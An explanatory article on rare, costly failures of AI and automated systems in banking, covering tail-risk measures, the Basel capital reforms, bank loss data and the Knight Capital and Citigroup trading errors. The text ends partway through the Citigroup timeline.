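# Rare failures of AI in banking and the design of oversight around them

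## What tail risk is and why averages do not show it

Tail risk is the risk from events that are rare but very costly. The name comes from the curve statisticians draw of possible losses, in which small, common losses form the body and rare, enormous ones lie in the long, thin tail. Banks have worried about tail risk in lending and trading for decades. Artificial intelligence adds a new source of it, because an AI system can make a million decisions a month, and at that rate a one-in-ten-million error can be expected within about a year.

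Managers usually judge an AI system by an average, most often its accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy counts every error equally, no matter how much harm it does. A system can therefore keep an excellent score even when a handful of errors that barely lower the score cause nearly all of its harm.

### What banks use AI for

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists the main uses of AI in finance. Banks use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data, to score borrowers, spot fraud, and check customers and transactions for signs of money laundering. Trading firms use it to forecast volatility and search unusual data for signals. Chatbots answer routine questions and take payment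 and loan requests. Banks have been slower to let AI make core financial decisions, and the Board found little evidence of generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) trading entirely on its own.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 74% of the financial firms it surveyed around the world were at least piloting AI in customer support, 57% in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. About half (52%) were at least piloting AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools, such as making a payment, rather than only producing text.

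The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them answered detailed questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Large US banks are also cautious. They let customers' own agents see accounts but not move money unaided, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Ant International, however, has launched a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions, as PYMNTS reported in *AI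 Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

Firms tend to report their AI systems' results as averages. In 2022, according to a Financial Stability Board case study, a regional bank's models flagged more than 95% of bad loans to small and medium-sized businesses at least three months before the borrowers ran into trouble. That is a good result, but the figure counts loans without regard to their size, so it doesn't show whether the missed loans were small or the bank's largest.

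### Why one large loss weighs more than many small ones

Suppose a bank loses £240 million to errors. It matters a great deal whether the money goes in one day or over twelve years.

A bank lends mostly borrowed money. A hypothetical bank has £10 billion of assets, funded by £9.4 billion from depositors and other lenders and £600 million from shareholders. The shareholders' £600 million is the bank's equity, which absorbs losses before anyone else bears them. The bank earns £60 million a year before errors, and its supervisor wants equity of at least £450 million. If errors cost £20 million a year for twelve years, the bank still makes £40 million every year and never touches its equity. It can also build the £20 million into its fees. If the bank instead loses the whole £240 million in one year, that year's earnings cover a quarter of the loss and the rest reduces equity to £420 million,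 below the minimum. The bank must then raise capital or shrink, at a time when investors are least willing to help.

Money sent by mistake is also hard to recover. Many payment systems treat a payment as final once it settles, often within seconds, and after that the sending bank can only ask for the money back. A bank can refund a customer £20 and absorb the loss, but a £30 million loss is too large to ignore, and the recipient has a strong incentive to move the money on or argue in court to keep it.

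Legal liability also does not grow in proportion to the error. A customer who is £20 short will want £20, but a company whose £30 million payment never arrives may lose a deal or default on a debt, and it will claim for that as well as for the £30 million. Supervisors may also open an investigation into a large error, while they would leave occasional small ones to the bank's complaints desk.

A visible loss can also shake depositors' confidence and lead them to withdraw their money quickly. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds, and the next day its customers withdrew $42 billion. The loss came from rising interest rates rather than software, but the withdrawals it set off were more than twenty times as large.

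How much harm a large loss does depends on its size relative to the bank's equity. A bank with £50 billion of equity can absorb a £30 million mistake without strain, and losing that sum at once does it about as much harm as losing the same amount through many small failures. Rare failures may still account for most of the money it loses.

### Frequency, severity and the measures of a tail

Two quantities describe any stream of failures. Frequency, written λ, is the average number of failures in a period. Severity, written X, is how much harm one failure does. If the number of failures does not depend on their size, the expected loss for the period is the product of the two averages:

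E[L] = λ × E[X]

Here L is the total loss in the period, and E[ ] means the average over all possible outcomes. Very different patterns of failure can give the same product. A hundred failures a month at £1,000 each give an expected loss of £100,000 a month, and so does a £100 million failure that happens on average once in a thousand months.

Losses are heavy-tailed when the largest are so large that a few events make up much of the total. Two textbook curves show the difference. In an exponential distribution, the chance of a loss above a given size falls by the same factor with every extra pound, and the largest 1% of losses make up about 6% of the total. In a Pareto distribution the chance falls much more slowly:

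P(X > x) = (m / x)^a, for x above a minimum loss m

The number a sets how heavy the tail is. For a above 1, the largest fraction p of losses makes up a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. With a = 1.2, the largest 1% of losses account for about 46% of all the money lost. At a = 1 or below, the average is infinite, and the observed average never settles, however long the record. Even when the true average is finite, most short records understate it because they miss the biggest losses. This matters in practice because the loss records of large US banks are heavy-tailed rather than exponential.

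Risk managers have two standard ways to put a number on the tail. Value at risk is the loss that a bank exceeds only with a stated small probability. At a confidence level c, such as 99%:

VaR(c) = the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ 1 − c

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. Some authors call it conditional value at risk. It averages the value at risk over every level from c up to 1:

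ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1

With a hundred equally likely outcomes, the 95% value at risk is the sixth-worst loss, and the 95% expected shortfall is the average of the five worst. If the worst loss were ten times larger, the expected shortfall would rise sharply, but the value at risk would not change.

### Why the Basel Committee changed its measure

From 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for bank regulators, let banks use value at risk to calculate the capital they needed for market risk, the risk of losses from moves in market prices. Trading losses in the 2007–09 financial crisis showed that this capital was too low. In July 2009, as a stopgap, the Committee added a second value-at-risk figure that banks had to calculate for stressed markets.

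The repair did not fix the main fault. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) states that both figures "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability of occurring". This gave banks a reason to hold positions with little risk in normal conditions but a great deal in the tail.

Value at risk can miss rare, large losses. For example, a trading desk that sells insurance against a crash might collect £100,000 on 995 days in every 1,000 and lose £50 million on each of the other five. The chance of a loss on any day is 0.5%, so the desk's 99% value at risk shows no loss, even though the desk loses about £150,000 a day on average. Its 97.5% expected shortfall, the average over the worst 25 days in 1,000, is a loss of £9.9 million. A bank would therefore reward the desk if it set capital by value at risk, but not if it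 used expected shortfall.

The Basel Committee proposed the switch to expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). It adopted the measure in the final standard, saying the aim was to capture tail risk prudently (Basel Committee, 2016). The standard also dropped the assumption that a bank can always exit a position within ten days, which had failed badly in the crisis, and set periods of up to 120 days for assets that are hard to sell.

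The rules use a 97.5% level for expected shortfall where they had used 99% for value at risk. On a bell curve the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations respectively, so the lower level does not relax the standard there. They differ more when the tail is fat. The 97.5% expected shortfall is 1.19 times the 97.5% value at risk on a bell curve, but 1.58 times on a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for fat-tailed market returns.

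Expected shortfall, however, is hard to check against experience. To test a 99% value at risk, a bank counts the days on which losses exceeded it, and expects two or three a year. To test an expected shortfall, the bank has to judge the average size of those few losses. The regulators proposed to keep testing models against value at risk even while setting capital by expected shortfall. This combination looked odd to some, according to *In-depth introduction* in the trade publication Risk.net.

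A bank that computes expected shortfall from a quiet stretch of history will get a small number. The Basel Committee's rule text, *Internal models approach*, therefore requires banks to calibrate the figure to the worst twelve months for their portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007, which includes the 2008 crisis. A new AI system presents the same problem, but it has no bad year on record to calibrate against.

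The new rules are not yet in force everywhere. Australia, Canada, China and Japan had gone ahead with the wider Basel package by January 2026, according to Mondaq, while the European Union had twice put off the market-risk part. US regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026 that would make a standardised method the default and let banks use their own market-risk models only with supervisors' approval (Simpson Thacher, 2026). A payment that an AI system sends to the wrong place is an operational loss, meaning a loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events such as fraud. Other capital rules cover operational losses, but the same reasoning about tails applies to them.

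### A payments assistant that is right 99.9% of the time

In this invented example, a bank's AI assistant handles 1,000,000 payments a month. Few banks yet let an agent initiate payments, but the same arithmetic applies to any high-volume system. The assistant makes a small error in one payment in 1,000, which costs £20 to correct, and a disastrous one in every 10 million, which costs £30 million.

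| | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per payment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected number a month | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Cost of each | £20 | £30 million |
| Expected cost a month | £20,000 | £3 million |
| Share of all errors | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Share of expected cost | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The one error in ten thousand that is large accounts for more than 99% of the expected cost, but almost nobody watching the system would know it. The chance that a month of one million payments passes without a large error is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, which is about e^(−0.1), or 90%. For a year of 12 million payments, it is e^(−1.2), or 30%. So in nine months out of ten, the bank's records show errors costing about £20,000, and in three years out of ten, they show about £240,000 for the whole year. The expected cost is a little over £36 million a year.

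Accuracy does not reveal a rare, very large error. A system that makes 1,000 small errors in a million decisions in a month is 99.9000% accurate. One additional error of £30 million lowers that to 99.8999%. The number of small errors varies by about 32 from month to month through chance alone (the square root of 1,000), so one more error of any kind can't be distinguished from normal variation.

A more accurate system can have a higher expected cost. Suppose a new version of the assistant halves the small errors, which raises accuracy to 99.95% and saves £10,000 a month. If it also makes large errors a tenth more common, that adds £300,000 a month to the expected cost. A manager who compares the two versions by accuracy will pick the new one, even though it increases the expected cost by £290,000 a month overall.

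The two tail measures behave here much as they did on the trading desk. The 90% value at risk for a month is about £21,600, because large errors occur in slightly fewer than 10% of months and so fall just beyond the cut-off. At 91% it rises to about £30 million. A measure that changes more than a thousandfold when the confidence level moves by one point is a poor guide to risk. The 90% expected shortfall is about £30 million, and it is much less sensitive to the exact confidence level.

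A stricter level of value at risk still misses large errors if they are rare enough. Suppose large errors are one in a billion. Their expected cost is still £30,000 a month, more than that of all the small errors together, but they now occur in only one month in a thousand. The 99% value at risk falls back to about £21,500, while the 99% expected shortfall is about £3 million.

A bank can calculate these figures only if it knows the rate of large errors. It does not know that rate after a year without any, and an expected shortfall calculated from that year's data would also be about £20,000.

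### How many clean tests a rare failure takes

One remedy is to test the assistant before trusting it. How many tests would show that large errors are rarer than one in 10 million?

Let p be the unknown chance that a single test ends in a large error, and suppose n independent tests produce none. The chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

If p were high, a clean run would be very unlikely. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out every p for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. The boundary lies where

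(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

If n independent tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To bring this limit down to one in 10 million, the bank needs about 30 million tests without a large error, which equals two and a half years of the assistant's entire traffic. If one large error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank needs about 47 million tests in all.

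The rule also shows how little an ordinary test proves. A test of 10,000 cases without a large error does not rule out an error rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 large errors a month on a million monthly payments. A month of live traffic without a large error lowers that limit to 3 in a million. This is still thirty times the rate in the example, and at £30 million an error it would mean losses of £90 million a month.

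The tests must also be independent and resemble the payments the assistant will handle. An engineer can produce 30 million test cases in an afternoon by varying the names and amounts in a thousand templates, but if the assistant fails on either all or none of the cases from each template, that is closer to a thousand tests. Every result needs a check good enough to catch a large error. Strictly, the count of tests also starts again whenever the model changes, which can happen often. The Financial Stability Board names version changes as one cause of worsening performance.

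The Basel Committee faces the same problem in its own rules. For the risk that borrowers and issuers default, it kept value at risk and set it at 99.9% over one year, a loss that a bank should exceed once in a thousand years. By the rule of three, direct evidence for that rate would take about 3,000 years without such a loss. The Committee concedes that robust direct testing against past results "will not be possible" at this level. Banks have to rely on stress tests and detailed scenarios instead, and the Committee does not allow them to limit these to events that have already happened. AI researchers have similarly looked for methods that estimate rare failures from fewer tests.

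## What the loss records of large US banks show

Banks can also study rare failures through their past losses. The largest US banks report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve, event by event. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) matches these confidential reports with data on how many AI specialists each bank employed, to test whether banks that invest more in AI lose more to errors, fraud and lawsuits. The data also show how much of the total loss comes from a few large events.

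### How concentrated the losses are

The sample has 259,408 losses from 2010 to 2018 at 36 bank holding companies, the parent companies of US banking groups. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets. Banks had different thresholds for recording a loss, so McLemore and Mihov excluded losses below $20,000, the highest threshold in use. Studies that rely on publicly reported losses have much smaller samples. Two earlier ones had about 7,300 and 2,426 events.

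The average bank lost $181 million a quarter, with a standard deviation of $645 million. The median was only $20.8 million, and even the 75th percentile, $115 million, was well below the average, so a quarterly loss of average size was unusually large. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trades of 2012, equal to over eight years of losses for the average bank in the sample.

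Some of this spread exists only because some banks are much bigger than others. To allow for that, McLemore and Mihov divided each loss by the bank's assets before ranking the events. Their averages give these shares:

| Events, ranked by size relative to the bank's assets | Share of asset-scaled losses |
|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 82% |
| Largest 5% | 90% |
| Largest 10% | 93% |
| Remaining 90% | 7% |

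Under an exponential distribution, the largest 1% of losses would make up about 6% of the total amount lost. The average bank had 252 losses a quarter, two or three of them in the top 1%. Preventing the smallest 90% of its losses would have saved it about 7% of the money it lost.

Regulators sort operational losses into seven types. About 70% of the money was lost through "clients, products and business practices", which includes mis-selling, breaches of duty to customers, and the resulting fines and settlements. A little under a fifth was lost through failures of execution and processing, which would normally include a misdirected payment.

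### What went with more AI investment

McLemore and Mihov measured a bank's AI investment by the share of its staff with AI skills, using a method that the economist Tania Babina and three colleagues published in 2024. Babina's team took about 15,000 skills from online job advertisements and calculated how often each appeared alongside core AI terms such as "machine learning". A core AI skill was also requested in 97.1% of the advertisements that asked for long short-term memory, a type of neural network, and in 0.3% of those that asked for Microsoft Office. The team then used a large database of CVs to find people whose jobs, patents or publications involved AI.

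The average score for the banks was 0.065. The paper defines the measure as a percentage, so this would be roughly one employee in 1,500. The measure counts specialists the bank employs, so it would miss the same technology bought from a supplier.

The main regression was:

Loss(i, t) = β(t) + β₁ × AI(i, t−1) + β₂ × Controls(i, t−1) + error

Loss(i, t) is bank i's operational losses in quarter t, divided by its assets, and β(t) accounts for shocks that hit every bank in that quarter. AI(i, t−1) is the bank's share of AI specialists in the year before. The controls include the bank's size, growth, profitability, leverage, bad loans and financial patents. The coefficient β₁ measures the difference in losses between otherwise similar banks with larger and smaller shares of AI specialists.

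An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment was associated with 24% higher losses, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank, which had $174 billion of assets. That is a large increase in investment: an average bank's share of AI specialists would rise to more than two and a half times its level. The regression explains only about 7% of the variation in losses, so most of that variation has little to do with AI staffing.

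In *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, a short summary for the Richmond Fed, Mihov and McLemore (2025) write that 10% more AI investment raises losses by 4%. The coefficients in the paper itself imply a smaller increase for an average bank, about 1.5%, or 3% in the version meant to isolate cause and effect.

Each standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with an estimated 17% more losses and a 13% larger average loss. Tail events increased more the rarer they were, from 22% for the largest tenth of losses to 30% for the largest hundredth. The largest 1% of events accounted for about 84% of the additional dollar losses associated with AI, so a bank that tracked only its everyday errors would have seen little of the difference.

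The link was statistically clear for external fraud and client-related losses, and weaker for system failures. McLemore and Mihov suggest that AI gives criminals new ways to attack banks, that biased lending models lead to lawsuits, and that new tools work poorly with old systems. They illustrate the danger of fast automation with Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss, which ordinary software caused. But they do not trace individual losses to an AI system, so these explanations are plausible guesses.

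System failures, the type that sounds most like AI malfunctioning, account for only about 1% of the estimated increase, compared with 35% for client-related losses and 25% for external fraud. The estimate for execution errors, such as misdirected payments, was positive but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The study is therefore better evidence about fraud and legal liability at banks that adopt AI than about expensive mistakes by AI systems.

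### Did AI cause the losses?

Banks with high losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them, or some third factor might lead a bank both to hire specialists and to lose money. McLemore and Mihov addressed both possibilities with an instrument, a variable that affects AI hiring and should affect losses only through that hiring. Their instrument was the share of each bank's science and technology staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities already strong in AI research. Banks tend to recruit from the same universities year after year, so a bank with these ties found it easier to hire scarce AI graduates later. Commercial interest in AI took off only around 2012, so banks are unlikely to have built these ties in order to hire AI specialists.

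The instrumented estimate was about twice the plain one. One explanation is that counting specialists is a noisy measure of AI investment, and such noise biases the plain estimate towards zero. Another is that the instrument reflects something besides AI, since banks that recruit from leading research universities may also run more complicated businesses, with more ways to lose money. McLemore and Mihov added controls for ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science, for local labour markets, for region and for each bank's losses in 2000–2009. The estimate stayed positive throughout, although its p-value rose to 0.07 with the labour-market controls.

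The small number of banks is a harder problem to solve. Each bank has a single value of the instrument, fixed in 2010, so the 852 quarterly observations are in effect a comparison of 36 banks. Because so few events make up most of the losses, bad luck at two or three banks could change the result considerably.

McLemore and Mihov also found that losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff, and that the effect disappeared a year later. They think this reflects early problems as banks connect new tools to old systems and staff learn to use them. If so, each new deployment brings risk, and established systems are safer. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the main regression, which links losses to the level of AI staffing and not to its growth. The two results can both hold if the banks with the most AI specialists were also the ones still adding them.

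The same test should show whether losses come before AI hiring. McLemore and Mihov conclude that they do not, because hiring in the following year did not predict current losses at conventional levels of significance. This conclusion seems too strong. The estimate for the following year's hiring was nearly half the size of the main effect, with a p-value of 0.107, so the test cannot rule out a moderate effect of losses on later hiring.

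The link between AI and higher losses was weaker at banks with strong risk management, which is the most useful finding for managers. For banks above the median in risk management, the estimates even imply that more AI went with lower losses. The evidence is thin, though, because the index of risk-management quality covers only 17 of the 36 banks and stops in 2013. Each bank's 2013 score was carried forward to 2018, so more than half of the nine-year period rests on old scores. A bank that scored well in 2013 would still count as well run even if its controls had since deteriorated.

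New technology in general may be part of the explanation. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, found that US banks with more financial patents also had higher operational losses and more tail events. Again, the link was stronger where risk management was weak. The AI study controls for patents, but this only partly accounts for new technology because a bank can change its technology in many ways without patenting anything.

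The data also end four years before the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about language models and none about agents that make payments. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) studied 809 US financial institutions up to 2025 and estimated that adopting generative AI cut return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. But Kikuchi counted an institution as an adopter if its filings mentioned generative AI, and measured profitability, which falls when a bank spends heavily on new systems even if nothing goes wrong. There is no comparable study of operational losses from generative AI.

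The evidence makes it likely that AI investment and large operational losses were correlated at big US banks in the 2010s. It is plausible that AI caused the losses, but this has not been established.

### Evidence that AI lowers other risks

AI also appears to make some parts of a bank's business safer. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, used confidential survey data to compare banks by how much AI they used. Banks that used more AI lent more to distant small businesses, which they knew less about, and those borrowers defaulted less often. The study used each bank's proximity to AI suppliers as an instrument for its AI use, and found no similar effect for cloud computing or other software. McLemore and Mihov cite another study by Ebrahimitorki and Kim, in which commercial banks that adopted AI had fewer bad loans.

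In *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) looked beyond banking and found that firms that invested more in AI had steadier sales, earnings and cash flows than firms that invested less.

These findings can all be true alongside higher tail losses. AI is good at prediction, and better predictions help a bank avoid bad borrowers. They don't stop a criminal from exploiting a new payment system. Volatility is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a bank's quarterly earnings have a standard deviation of £10 million, and AI reduces this to £8 million but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each quarter of losing £100 million. The new standard deviation is

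√(8² + 0.001 × 0.999 × 100²) ≈ £8.6 million

Earnings have become steadier, but the bank now risks losing ten times their old standard deviation at once. The chance that the loss doesn't occur in ten years is about 96%, so a researcher with ten years of data would probably see only the improvement.

Evidence from China shows the opposite even for volatility. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk‐Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024. When a bank's AI intensity rose by one standard deviation, its Z-score, a measure of distance from default, was about 22% lower the next year. Earnings became more volatile and profitability fell, while capital hardly changed. The fall in Z-score was larger at banks with little liquidity or unstable funding. However, the paper measures AI intensity by counting keywords in annual reports, and two of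 the three keyword groups are about cloud computing and big data, so the result may reflect digital expansion as much as AI.

### When a fitted loss curve has no average

Banks have tried to calculate capital requirements from loss records like these. Under Basel II, the Basel Committee's earlier rules, large banks could use their own models of operational risk. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn describe the usual method. A bank divided its losses into 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of loss. For each cell, it modelled how often losses occurred and how large they were, combined the two into a distribution of the year's total, and took the 99.9% value at risk. The capital requirement was the sum of the 56 figures.

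Everything depended on the curve for large losses. If they follow a Pareto distribution with minimum loss m, the average loss is

E[X] = a × m / (a − 1), for a above 1

As a falls towards 1, the average grows without limit. If a is 1 and the minimum loss is $20,000, losses between $20,000 and $200,000 contribute about $46,000 to the average. Losses between $200,000 and $2 million are ten times larger but ten times rarer, so they contribute another $46,000. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. If a is below 1, each band contributes more than the one before.

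*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a simple example of a quantity with an infinite average, which is 1 divided by a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. The average is infinite because numbers very close to zero, which give very large results, come up just often enough.

The US loss records come close to this boundary. A Pareto distribution would give the shares in the table above if a were about 1.04. This estimate is rough because the table pools banks of different kinds, and it may be too high because a nine-year record can miss the largest losses.

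Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined how tails this heavy affect banks' capital models. (LDA stands for loss distribution approach, the method with the 56 cells.) Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the average loss is, so banks can't use it here. Value at risk remains finite but becomes extremely sensitive to *a*.

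Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above $2 million, and these follow a Pareto distribution. In a very bad year one loss accounts for nearly the whole total, so the 99.9% value at risk, v, is roughly the size that the year's largest loss exceeds with probability 0.001:

10 × ($2 million / v)^a = 0.001

v = $2 million × 10,000^(1/a)

| a | Average loss above $2 million | 99.9% value at risk for the year |
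|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12 million | $4.3 billion |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $20 billion |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $200 billion |

The bank can't tell from its own records which row is right. After ten years it has recorded about 100 losses above $2 million. The usual estimate of a from k losses has a standard error of about a/√k, or a tenth of a here. If the estimate is 1.0, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2, and the capital requirement anywhere from $4.3 billion to $200 billion. The average bank in McLemore and Mihov's sample had $504 billion of assets, so the top of that range would be about 40% of its assets.

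Very heavy tails also reverse the benefit of diversification. Normally, the combined risk of two independent business lines is less than the sum of their separate risks, because they seldom have their worst years at the same time. With a = 0.8, the combined value at risk of two identical lines is about 2^(1/0.8), or 2.4, times that of one line, whereas addition would give 2. Either line can suffer a loss big enough to ruin the bank, so having both nearly doubles the chance of ruin. Adding up the figures for 56 cells, normally a cautious method, therefore understates the risk for losses like these.

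A bank's losses have some upper limit, so their true average is finite, and only the fitted curve has an infinite average. Adding a cap to the model doesn't fix it, because the average then depends on a cap that the bank has to choose with almost no data near it. With a = 0.8, capping each loss at $10 billion gives an average of $47 million for losses above $2 million, while a cap of $100 billion gives $79 million.

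### Why regulators replaced the models with a formula

The Basel Committee consulted on a standard formula for operational risk in March 2016 and adopted a final version in December 2017. The formula was to replace the simpler methods and banks' own models from January 2022, according to IOR, a professional institute for operational risk.

The main official reason was comparability. BIS, which hosts the Committee, says in a summary of the reforms that the new constraints on internal models were meant to reduce "unwarranted variability" in banks' calculations. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that earlier standards had given banks more leeway in modelling their risks, and that the Committee wanted to make their figures easier to compare. Because the losses were so heavy-tailed, some of that variability was unavoidable. Two competent modellers working from the same hundred losses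 could defend capital figures that differed by a factor of more than forty, and a bank had a reason to prefer the lower one.

The formula starts from the size of a bank's business, taken from its financial statements. It can then apply a multiplier for the bank's past losses, but regulators may set that multiplier to one, which removes the loss history from the calculation. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that national regulators have made different choices.

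The United States has been slower to change. The March 2026 proposal includes a "non-modeled approach for operational risk" at the largest banks, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Regulators would calculate a "business indicator component" as a proxy for business volume and multiply it by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets, the total on which they base capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The total capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of 12.5 is 1, so a bank would hold capital equal to the component itself. The rules were still proposals in July 2026, when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) appeared.

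A formula based on volume avoids the problem of estimating a, but it does not account for how a bank does its work. Two banks with the same business volume would have the same capital requirement even if one had staff approve its large payments and the other let an AI agent send them unchecked. The requirement would not reflect the second bank's extra tail risk, so that bank would have to control the risk through the design of the system.

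## Two trading errors: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Securities firms have let software act on its own for longer than most of the financial industry, and regulators have published detailed accounts of two of their errors. In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares in under 14 minutes. Neither case involved learned AI, since Knight's software followed fixed rules and Citigroup's error began with a person. Both are relevant to AI agents because the size of the loss depended on which orders the firm's systems let through and how soon somebody stopped them.

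### Knight's missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was SMARS, an automated router that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which then had no working way to stop sending orders.

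In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the old Power Peg code so that the flag would start the new function instead. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

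The programme began on 1 August:

- **8:01 a.m.** Some early orders reached the router, and a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts.
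- **Over the next 45 minutes or so** Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a repair they removed the new code from the seven good servers, so the flag started Power Peg on those as well.

By the time Knight stopped the erroneous orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 each. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had a short position (shares sold but not owned) of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost $460 million getting out of these positions.

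### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

Knight had several controls, and some of them registered the error.

| Control | What happened on 1 August | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The 212 customer orders passed | The fault was in the router itself |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% from the market | Did not apply | It left out orders received early for the opening auction |
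| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | The account went far over it | Knight had not linked the limit to order entry |
| Position monitor | Showed the positions, with delays and errors | It displayed no limits, sent no alerts and could not block orders |
| Automatic emails | 97 before the open | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them |
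| Automatic shutdown after trading losses | Did not apply | It covered only some strategies of one trading group |

The error at Knight got through without anyone overriding a control, because the controls that recorded it could not block orders and the firm's order-blocking controls did not cover it.

With the missing link in place, the $2 million limit would have kept Knight's loss to a tiny fraction of $460 million. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and 7% of $2 million is $140,000. The loss would have been somewhat larger than that, because a system takes time to react and the account also held other trades.

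Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, sent out wrong prices on the Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the 2012 loss, the first brought under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

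### What each minute cost

If Knight's loss grew at a constant rate, it lost

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

A stop after five minutes would then have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved $409 million.

The true rate was probably not constant. The failed repair spread the fault to more servers partway through, which would have made later minutes more expensive. Knight was also pushing prices against itself. In 37 stocks it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. On the other hand, a burst of orders at the open could have done much of the damage early. A simple formula covers these possibilities, with t as the number of minutes before the stop:

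Loss(t) = $460 million × (t / 45)^k

| How the loss grew | k | Loss after 5 minutes | Saved by stopping then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest at the start | 0.5 | $153 million | $307 million |
| Constant rate | 1 | $51 million | $409 million |
| Accelerating | 2 | $6 million | $454 million |

Even in the least favourable of these cases, stopping after five minutes saves two-thirds of the money. Software can act well within that time, but people may struggle to find a fault, agree on its cause and decide to disconnect a major system. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

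### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) both reconstruct the error. (The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.)

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client's trade left Citigroup exposed to a fall in world share prices. A trader decided to offset part of this risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was not working, so the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system.

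| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the number of index units to sell instead of the dollar value, which creates a basket of $444 billion in 349 stocks |
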